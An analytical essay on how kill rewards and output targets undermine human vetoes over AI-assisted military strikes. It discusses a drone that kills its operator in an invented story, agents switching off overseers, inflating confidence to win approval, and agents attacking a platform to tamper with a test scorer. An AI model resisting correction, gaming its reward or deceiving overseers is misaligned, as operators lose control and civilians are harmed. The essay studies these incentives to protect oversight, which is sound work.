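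A strike planner can go wrong without any trick of this kind. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained programs to propose complete air-strike plans in a commercial wargame. Crewed aircraft had to survive, return with enough fuel and stay out of closed airspace. The reward depended mainly on targets destroyed and crewed aircraft surviving, and it did not account for closed airspace. The researchers compared programs that had to respect the limits with one that only maximised the reward.

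The unconstrained program earned the highest reward and broke a limit in 1,325 of its 3,000 test missions, or 44 per cent. A thousand of these violations were entries into closed airspace. In one of the five scenarios, it flew through closed airspace on every test mission in all three training runs, because the closed routes earned slightly more reward than the open ones the programs had found. This hardly surprised the researchers, who had included the program to see what it would do without stated limits. Designers of a real system might leave out a limit without realising it, as the first X-62A simulations left out the strength of the airframe.

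The other 325 violations were losses of crewed aircraft. Survival counted towards the reward, but only as one item among several, so success elsewhere could make up for a loss. If a mission has four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by about 0.09 points, while destroying every target adds 0.40. Ignoring the smaller terms, a plan that sacrifices an aircraft scores better if it raises the share of target value destroyed by more than 22 percentage points. Success elsewhere could also make up for a penalty for killing a protected person, unless that penalty was larger than anything the system could gain.

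### What is known about fielded weapons

Companies have begun to fly agents trained by reinforcement learning on combat aircraft. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic against another Gripen with a human pilot. It manoeuvred the aircraft and gave commands to fire to a safety pilot, who could take back control at any time. Centaur learned by fighting simulated opponents that were themselves learning, a method called self-play, but Helsing (2025) does not disclose what the training rewarded. Saab, which makes the Gripen E, has since tested its own agent on the aircraft in beyond-visual-range trials (Singsit, 2026). In the United States, DARPA (2026) is testing AI agents on F-16s whose pilots can take back control with a switch.

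These were all test flights, and none of the accounts describes a fielded weapon that learns from a reward for kills. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because developers have little reason to publish their reward functions.

A weapon can also be fully autonomous without any such reward. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats a claim by Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024 with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators who flew in other drones afterwards found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for the attack. He says engineers programmed the drones before launch, and he does not suggest that the software learned from its hits.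 The defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target. There is therefore public evidence of kill rewards in simulators and one claim of full autonomy at the front, but none of a weapon that combines the two.

### An archive of strikes

A target recogniser learns differently from a simulated pilot. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, which relies on feedback about a system's actions, from supervised learning, in which people supply the correct label for every example. An annotator marks a picture "tank", the recogniser guesses, and training moves its next guess closer to the label. Because this training never rewards a strike, the recogniser does not pursue kills, even if every image came from a strike video. It may still misjudge who is a target, and its mistakes will depend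 on which pictures people collected and how they labelled them.

Ukraine has one of the largest known collections. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Avengers Labs, a training platform from the team behind the DELTA battlefield system, holds about five million annotated images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones. Most of them came from DELTA. Britain made a deal for access in August 2026, and 12 of the 92 British companies that applied have received it. Denmark's military AI centre gained access in November. Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October, up from about 105,800 in January, so the supply of footage is growing fast.

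An archive that grows in this way probably contains few cases of crews correctly holding fire. A crew can earn points by uploading video of a strike, but if it decides that a man is surrendering and leaves him alone, it has no similar reason to upload anything unless it captures him. This is an inference from the incentives, since Averre does not give the share of images that come from claimed strikes or say whether any show a crew holding fire. All the image subjects he lists are military targets, but the list may be incomplete.

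An archive made up mostly of strikes could make a bad recogniser hard to detect. Suppose crews film 1,000 people, of whom 900 are soldiers they may lawfully attack and 100 are civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The crews judge every case correctly, but they upload all 900 strikes and only five of the 100 cases in which they held fire. A recogniser that labels everybody a target would be right about 900 of the 905 people in the archive, or 99.4 per cent. At the front it would be right about 90 per cent of people, and it would label all 100 who should be spared as targets.

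Testing might not expose this. Developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. Cases missing from the collection would then be missing from both parts. Labels could also be wrong. If a crew attacked a man who had already surrendered and reviewers accepted the strike, an annotator who saw only a soldier might well label him "infantry", and the crew's mistake would enter the training data.

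The problem is probably smaller for vehicles, because a tank looks much the same whether or not anyone fires at it. Strike videos also show plenty of trees, fields and empty road, from which a recogniser can learn what is not a target. DELTA also takes in satellite images and reconnaissance feeds, some of which must show people whom nobody attacked. However, reconnaissance units earn points for spotting targets, so the footage they have most reason to submit may also overrepresent targets. The best additions would be cases in which an operator examined a possible target and decided not to strike, with the reason recorded. British and Danish developers could collect such cases themselves, but recognisers trained only on the Ukrainian archive may inherit its gaps.

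### What units choose to buy

Points can also influence software through the market, because units earn some for hits by AI-guided drones. The software in these drones recommends targets and steers in the last moments of flight, Fedorov says in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (The Guardian, 2025). The article does not give the size of the incentive. The later multiplier for new uses of unmanned systems might also benefit these drones, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not mention AI guidance when announcing it.

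A bonus for AI-guided hits makes units more likely to choose AI-guided drones, and ordinary points can then favour one design over another. Fedorov told The Guardian that the uploaded videos show officials which drones work best, and that units visit the leaders of the ranking to learn from them. Averre reports that manufacturers can follow their products' results almost in real time and adjust the designs. By November 2026 the market had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment. Units buy more of the designs that score well, and manufacturers learn from those designs, so the market can slowly push designs toward higher scores, as training on a reward does in a simulator, even if no engineer writes a reward for kills.

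Suppose two drone designs are identical except that the second's software marks figures as targets more readily. Over the same number of flights, each design finds 40 clear targets and kills 20 soldiers. The second also marks 20 unclear figures, its operators approve the strikes, and reviewers accept eight more kills, worth 96 points at twelve points each. The second design uses up 20 more drones, so it comes out ahead if each one costs less than 4.8 points, as basic attack drones and those with thermal cameras did in 2025. The maker of the first design would lose orders, and could win them back by making its software mark targets more readily.

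The market can reward caution, but only when it saves a unit money. A unit that attacks a decoy or a burned-out wreck loses a drone and should earn nothing, so units have good reason to prefer software that recognises both. But if reviewers mistake a surrendering soldier for a lawful target, the unit loses nothing by attacking him, and software that would have spared him looks worse in the results.

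There is no public evidence that Ukrainian units have chosen bolder software for this reason. Officials have a good reason to encourage AI guidance anyway, since steering a drone in the last moments of its flight makes the strike more precise. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptor drones, though these are used against aircraft and other drones, not people. Units also care about price, reliability and delivery times, and any of these may matter more than how the software treats an unclear figure. To find out, an auditor would need to compare orders for each design with the share of its proposed targets that operators rejected, but the ministry's published totals include neither.

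## Why a reward for kills works against a human veto

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, described a thought experiment to a conference in Britain as if the Air Force had run it as a simulation. In his account, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but an operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. The refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

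Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident had occurred, and no details of who first thought of it. In a statement quoted in Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), Hamilton still called the story "a plausible outcome" that nobody needed an experiment to recognise. Although an invented story is no evidence of how often trained systems would behave like this, it does describe an incentive, and simple arithmetic shows when that incentive exists and how large it is.

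### The price of a veto

Suppose a system finds 20 candidate targets on a mission and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. Its strikes always succeed, and its operator vetoes 30 per cent of them. If the system obeys, it strikes 14 targets and earns 140 points. If it ignores the vetoes, it strikes all 20 and earns 200. The veto therefore costs the system 60 points, which we can call its price:

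price of the veto = number of targets × points per kill × share vetoed

A careful operator vetoes more strikes when more of the proposed targets are unlawful, so a system that is worse at choosing targets would gain more from escaping the veto. If half of the 20 proposed targets were unlawful and the operator stopped all ten strikes, the reward lost to vetoes would rise to 100.

The number of points at stake also grows with the length of the mission. With 40 targets instead of 20, it doubles to 120, if training gives late targets as much weight as early ones. Many training methods give later rewards less weight. If each target counted for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the total would be about 26 points for 20 targets and 30 for 40, so a longer mission would add little.

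Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to control whether someone presses its shutdown button later. A more patient agent will make larger sacrifices. This makes design harder, because a system that plans a long mission has to care about what happens near the mission's end.

A system can also lose fewer points to vetoes without disobeying anyone. The best way is to propose better targets, but another is to make doubtful targets look more certain to the operator. Suppose two versions of a program propose the same 20 targets, but the second displays more confidence in its labels and receives four vetoes instead of six. It scores 160 points against 140, so training that compares the two will favour it. A version that had replaced two unlawful targets with lawful ones would also have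 scored 160, so the score doesn't show whether a system is making fewer mistakes or getting more of them approved.

Colombian officers who gained from weaker courts had a similar reason to weaken a check on their killings, but the program in this example can work against a veto without any representation of what a veto is.

### What a penalty leaves out

Designers could deduct points for ignoring the operator. In the first example, with a single deduction of 50 points, the system would still earn 150 by ignoring the vetoes and 140 by obeying them. A deduction of 70 would work for 20 targets but not for 40, where the system would earn 330 by disobeying and 280 by obeying. Designers can avoid this problem by deducting more than ten points for each strike the system carries out despite a veto, so that the total penalty grows with the number of vetoes it ignores.

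Even then, the penalty applies only to strikes that someone has vetoed. A system that prevented the operator from issuing a veto would break no rule and incur no penalty. This gap is central to Hamilton's story, in which the trainers had penalized killing the operator but not destroying the tower. They could penalize that too, and then whatever they thought of next, but the penalties would still cover only the conduct they had named. A penalty also has to be large enough to allow for the times it fails to apply. If the designers' software detects half of all violations, a 100-point penalty averages only 50 points per violation.

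A penalty can also discourage behaviour the operator needs. Suppose a targeting system explains its proposed strikes to an operator. If training penalised it for admitting doubt about a target, it might learn to leave the doubt out. The operator would then not know about one of the best reasons to veto the strike.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests a related problem in a small simulated world. An agent, the "child", earns one reward for its own activity and another for caring for an overseer, the "mother", who can interrupt it. The paper then considers an agent that can switch her off. In the training world, this agent does better to keep her only if the reward for care is at least about 82 per cent of its own reward. A care reward of 5 would be just enough if the agent's own reward were 6, but not if it were 7. A designer who raised the reward for kills and left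 the safety terms unchanged could cross a similar threshold without noticing.

The kind of oversight mattered too. When the agent's own reward was set at 6, it frequently switched the overseer off in all five training runs of each version labelled "STOP". In the versions labelled "correction", the probability of its doing so rounded to zero. These results come from one artificial world, so the figure of 82 per cent can't be applied to a drone. They show that a trained agent can comply with a safety measure and still remove the person the measure depends on.

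Rewarding the system for accepting vetoes can lead it to seek them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine that earns a large reward for shutting down. The machine shuts down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless. A targeting system that earned more for an accepted veto than for a kill would earn the most by proposing targets that its operator was sure to reject. Designers can instead try to set the rewards so that a veto neither helps nor hurts the system, but Carey shows that a small benefit from avoiding the veto can undo this neutrality.

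There may be no single reward that makes an agent accept human correction in every environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for agents that maximise the discounted sum of one numerical reward, no such reward can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across a whole class of environments. In these environments, people can shut the agent down, and the agent can permanently replace its rewards with higher ones. The proof does not show that any particular weapon will resist its operators, and most weapons presumably cannot rewrite their own rewards. But it gives designers a reason to consider alternatives to ever larger penalties.

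### The off-switch game

A machine need not lose reward by allowing a human veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that benefits from leaving its off switch alone. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Its payoff is the action's value to that person, which it does not know for certain.

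Applied to a strike, switching off means abstaining and letting the person decide means deferring. Suppose a strike is worth +10 if the target is lawful and −30 if it is not, and the system puts the chance that it is lawful at 0.7. Its choices are then worth:

acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

abstaining = 0

deferring = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The last line assumes that the person knows whether the target is lawful, approves the good strikes and stops the bad ones, which would have lowered the system's own score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Even if the system put the chance that the target was lawful at 0.99, acting would be worth 9.6 and deferring 9.9.

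If the reward is instead +10 for every kill, lawful or not, acting earns 10. Deferring to the same person, who still vetoes three strikes in ten, earns 7 on average. The vetoes are as well founded as before, but the reason for them no longer affects the reward, so each veto only lowers it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring never beats the better of the other two choices when the person's decision is unrelated to the payoff.

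Uncertainty gives a targeting system a reason to accept a veto only if the operator knows something that the system doesn't and that affects its reward. If a system earns points for kills and loses points for wasted missiles, it benefits when an operator stops it from firing at a decoy, but it loses the points for a kill when the operator stops it from firing at a surrendering soldier. Tests that use mostly decoys could therefore make the system look more willing to accept vetoes than it would be in combat.

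The problem extends beyond rewards for kills. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a possible human override lowers an agent's expected success at almost any goal if the agent expects the override neither to tell it anything about the goal nor to correct its mistakes. Adding a 30-point penalty for an unlawful strike does not help if the system is certain that all 20 of its targets are lawful, because it will then expect every veto to be a mistake that loses it 10 points. Clark adds that a possible override can instead raise expected success if the agent expects its overseers to catch errors it would otherwise make. A system rewarded for every kill cannot expect that benefit from a veto that saves a civilian, because its reward does not treat killing the civilian as an error.

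### When the person errs or knows less

The result of the off-switch game depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in war. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists several: the person and the machine share the same payoff, asking the person does not reduce that payoff, and the two interact only once. In the original game, the person also knows everything relevant that the machine knows.

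People make mistakes, for a start. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out what deferring is worth when they do. Let *p* be the system's probability that the target is lawful, and *e* the chance that the operator gives the wrong answer, whether by refusing a lawful strike or approving an unlawful one. With the payoffs above:

value of deferring = 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 30(1 − *p*)*e*

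| System's probability that the target is lawful | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the operator never errs | Operator error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2 | 7 | 44% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

At 70 per cent, the system's next best choice is to abstain, so even a poor operator is worth asking. At 99 per cent, it does better to act alone unless the operator is nearly perfect. The table uses the system's own probability, which may be wrong. Suppose a recogniser trained on an archive of strikes gives targets a 99 per cent chance of being lawful when only 90 per cent of them are, and its operator errs in 5 per cent of cases. At the system's estimate, deferring is worth about 9.4 and acting 9.6, so it acts. At the true rate, deferring is worth 8.4 and acting only 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident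 agent will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

Some disobedience is defensible on these grounds. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual. They prove that when people make mistakes, a robot that correctly infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order. The best robot in their model obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational.

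That proof assumes the robot has an accurate model of what people care about. When the model leaves out something that matters to them, Milli and colleagues find that the robot obeys less than it should. A targeting system that cannot represent surrender, for example, might treat a sound veto as the operator's mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, designers make robots err on the side of obedience. The case for this is stronger with weapons, because a wrongly approved strike cannot be undone, while a wrongly vetoed one can often take place later.

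Even when a human makes a good decision, the machine may not receive it correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant called Rob that is 90 per cent sure its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. Booking it at once has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5. That advantage would disappear if Rob misheard slightly more than one answer in a hundred, and a jammed radio link could easily cause more errors than that. Neth also points out that some agents would not value the answer. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn more, because the new evidence might mislead it. Designers might want a weapon to be cautious in this way.

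Delay has a similar effect. A system that is 95 per cent sure of its target gains 1.5 points by deferring to a perfect operator. But if one target in six escapes while the system waits, it scores higher by acting alone.

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can do better by not always deferring to a person, even when that person is perfectly rational and can freely communicate the final decision. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is old or modern, but only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system. Modern code crashes the old system, while old code does little harm on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because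 it uses what it knows about the code to decide when to ask.

An operator who sees one compressed video feed while the targeting system receives data from several sensors may be in the user's position. Showing the operator everything the system observes would solve the problem, because a fully informed person can safely make every decision in this model. Showing the operator only a little more may not solve it, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the machine defer less often.

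These objections all assume that the designers specified the right reward. Carey shows that if the programmed reward contains an error, a person's order to stop may not change the machine's expected reward, and the machine can then ignore the order. A reward for every kill contains such an error if the goal is to kill only lawful targets.

### Systems that cannot use the incentive

A veto can greatly reduce a system's reward even when the system can do nothing about it. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which almost certainly does not represent the possibility that people could shut it down. It could not stop them anyway, whatever goals it might be said to have. Clark similarly argues that an agent that would benefit from fewer overrides has an incentive to reduce them only if some available action would do so and gain more reward than it gives up.

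Designers can therefore protect a veto by limiting what the system can affect. An off switch is easier to protect this way than a person's judgement. A decision-support tool may have no control over the operator's equipment, but the operator relies heavily on its labels and confidence figures. If the tool's training rewards approved strikes, those labels and figures give it a way to influence the veto.

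The incentive to remove the veto also depends on how many future decisions the score covers. Suppose removing the veto would take a system as long as one strike. If the operator vetoes three strikes in ten, the system would give up an average of 7 points on the target it skipped and gain an average of 3 on each later one. Three more targets would more than make up for the loss. A system trained to maximise the score of each decision separately would be penalised for the loss but not rewarded for the later gains, so it might never learn to plan around the veto. It would still have a reason to win approval for its current strike, which would earn 10 points if the operator approved it and nothing otherwise.

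The arithmetic so far assumes that the system tries to maximise its score, as does Hamilton's story. The conference summary that Willison (2023) reposted describes the operator's refusals as interfering with the drone's "higher mission". But training on a reward need not give a system a mission, and may instead produce habits that fit the training environment and little else. As Clark acknowledges, the researcher Alex Turner, who led the best-known proofs that optimal agents tend to seek power, has argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise.

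Hamilton's drone could have learned to attack its operator only if the simulation included an operator it could attack, and if the drone tried this during training and scored better afterwards. The air-combat simulator of Selmonaj and colleagues contained only fighters, so a program trained in it could not have learned either to get round a veto or to accept one. The program's behaviour would be hard to predict if engineers added an operator later. Clark cites a mathematical argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent which has learned a goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. That argument assumes the agent has learned a goal, which is the point in dispute.

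### Evidence from trained systems

No public experiment has tested a targeting system rewarded for kills against a human veto. The nearest evidence comes from language models and general-purpose agents. Thornley cites research from 2022 in which language models sometimes produced text expressing a desire to avoid shutdown because it would stop them from achieving their goals. This shows that models can produce the argument, which is common in their training data, but not that they would act on it.

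In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This makes it harder to dismiss Hamilton's story by arguing that trained systems never act to raise their scores. It is weaker evidence about vetoes, because the agents were trying to pass an automatic test, not to stop a person from interrupting them, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

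## How output targets press on the people who approve strikes

An army can weaken the human veto over strikes by judging the people who approve them on how many targets they approve, or how quickly. Careful review then counts as lost output, although the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A trained system may also score better when people veto fewer of its strikes, but the pressure on reviewers can exist without one. Officers in Vietnam whose promotion depended on the body count felt a similar pressure, but they had to find their own targets, whereas software can now propose more targets than a small staff has time to read about.

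### What a minute of review costs

Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day and one officer must approve or reject each one. The officer would finish in about 33 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each target, but would need nearly 17 hours, or just over two eight-hour shifts, to spend ten minutes on each.

Suppose also that ten of the 100 proposals are wrong, that a ten-minute review catches nine errors in ten, and that a 20-second review catches none. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposal approves all 100, including the ten mistakes. An officer who spends ten minutes on each gets through 48 in an eight-hour shift, rejects about four and approves about 44. The second officer has 56 fewer approvals, about four because of rejections and 52 because there was no time to review the remaining proposals. A commander could therefore welcome every rejection and still push officers towards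 shorter reviews by comparing their approval totals.

Headquarters might instead measure the time from detection to strike. Ten minutes of review then add ten minutes to the figure, whatever the reviewer finds. Speed has military value. Hvylya quotes Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy director of operations at US Central Command, as saying that "shortening kill chains is universally good." *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) cites an American general who asked in 2021 whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about which robots in a swarm to engage. A missile launcher may drive away while an officer reads the file. A building stays where it is, so the same delay usually matters much less, but an average time for all strikes counts both delays equally.

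The reviewer's position can add to the pressure. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators almost always face pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. In his example, an operator who turns out to be right pleases everyone if they agreed with the software but changes nothing if they disagreed. A refusal is also hard to prove right, because the strike that would have exposed the mistake never happens.

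### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's evidence came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed him, the system listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

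Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why it had listed each person or examine the raw intelligence. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with about three years of work at ten minutes per name.

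Abraham's sources said that a manual check of several hundred names found an error rate of about 10 per cent, and that the army then approved Lavender for wide use. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had only a loose connection to the armed groups, or none. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man, however long the officer spent on it.

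Two of the sources also described pressure for more targets, though neither described a written quota. One said superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and the army lowered its threshold for attacking on days without enough highly rated names. Another recalled deciding alone to add about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its analysts use information management tools to help gather and study intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the military's position that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a reply quoted on the AI Incident Database,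 the military said its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each identification. In November 2023, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace".

The two sides partly describe different things, since an army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file would show how long the examinations lasted, but only the army has those records.

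### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Most public figures about the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support tool, concern speed and staffing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* compares the targeting cell that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in exercises in 2023 and 2024 with the one American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps matched the older cell's performance with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A year later, the head of the agency that runs part of Maven said the 20 could "even exceed" that performance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

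A senior targeting officer in the corps estimated that one person could process about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a research report saying that the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many of the decisions would not be strikes, and some strikes need little thought. Still, an army that publishes only these figures tells its officers that it values speed. The figures don't show how many proposals the 20 people rejected or how many of their approvals were right.

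When American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the Americans strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

Spending ten minutes reviewing each of those targets would take 57 hours of work a day, which seven people could do in eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each would take 43 people. Real vetting passes through intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders, and reviewers must also read the proposals they reject, so the true number would be several times higher, but still far below 2,000. The time reviewers had therefore depended on how many of them the military assigned and how early it started vetting, and the pace of the bombing did not by itself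 force them to hurry.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says the windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He also thinks American leaders paid too much attention to how many targets they had struck and confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. If leaders want the count to keep rising after a force has hit its best targets, its staff will have to propose weaker ones. Abraham's source described this happening in Gaza, but there is no comparable testimony from the Iran campaign.

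Cooper said in March that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nobody has shown otherwise, and critics mostly question how much that decision matters. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children. An initial American inquiry indicated that US forces had fired the missile. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

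Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform staff used to prepare targets.

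*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a person familiar with the process who said that the volume of targets and data could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for keeping entries up to date. Three others said that older targets might not have received fresh vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that an army needs checks to catch mistakes as the pressure to find more targets grows.

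Haste in February can explain at most part of the error, because the faults behind it were years old when the war began. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that an analyst had reportedly questioned the entry as early as 2019, yet officials kept revalidating the school as a military target. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found that staff had missed an analyst's note and that military computer systems did not communicate with one another. The rush to deliver target lists may explain why nobody corrected these faults at the last opportunity.

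People familiar with the Minab strike blamed humans, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Officials quoted by Klare also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. They may well be right, but pressure to produce targets can affect people whether a computer or an analyst put the building on the list. None of these accounts mentions a formal quota, so the strike is evidence about haste but does not show how scoring people on output would have affected it.

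The review after the strike also met obstacles. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, ending with a thorough study of all the intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, commanders had not ordered that study by early July. One source said that Pentagon leaders were in "damage control" and did not want a repeat of 2025, when such a study contradicted the president's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. The general whose agency wrote the 2025 study later lost his job. An American official, however, told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. The Pentagon had not released that investigation's findings by late November.

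### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers with plenty of time may still accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students with a reliable but imperfect computer aid noticed about 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with about 97 per cent for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

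Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman studied a task closer to targeting in a 2007 paper in the journal Human Factors. Participants in a simulated command post used an automated aid to match enemy targets with friendly weapons. Good advice made them faster. When the aid was wrong, participants who had received a recommended decision lost more accuracy than those who had received only organised information. This difference appeared when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but not when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Making a system more reliable can thus make its remaining errors harder for people to catch, at least when it recommends what to do.

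Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national-security context, and published the results in International Studies Quarterly in 2024. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The sample represented the general public, so the results are weak evidence about trained reviewers, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers too trusting.

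What people have to answer for also seems to matter. In a second simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found less automation bias among participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that an army could encourage careful review by making officers account for their accuracy, and that an army that asks mainly about totals may not get it. However, the participants were students in a simulator, with no careers at stake.

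None of these four experiments set a quota of strikes. To test the effect of a quota directly, researchers could randomly assign officers to three groups and give them all the same proposals, some with known errors. They would score the first group on approvals and the second on accuracy, and leave the third unscored. If the first group caught fewer errors than the third, the quota would be responsible.

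### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of targeting software argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before they had such tools, his people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour.

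Suppose an analyst using the old process Cukor describes handles ten targets in a ten-hour shift, and software then cuts data collection time by 90%. The analyst can use the saved time in several ways.

| | Targets per shift | Minutes collecting data, per target | Minutes analysing, per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 58 | 2 |
| All saved time goes to analysis | 10 | 6 | 54 |
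| Saved time is split | 40 | 6 | 9 |
| All saved time goes to output | 79 | 6 | 2 |

The last three rows use the same software, and what the unit's superiors reward will influence which row the unit ends up in. Even the last row fits CSIS's conclusion, since each target gets as much analysis as before. But if the analyst's error rate stays the same, 79 targets produce nearly eight times as many mistakes as ten.

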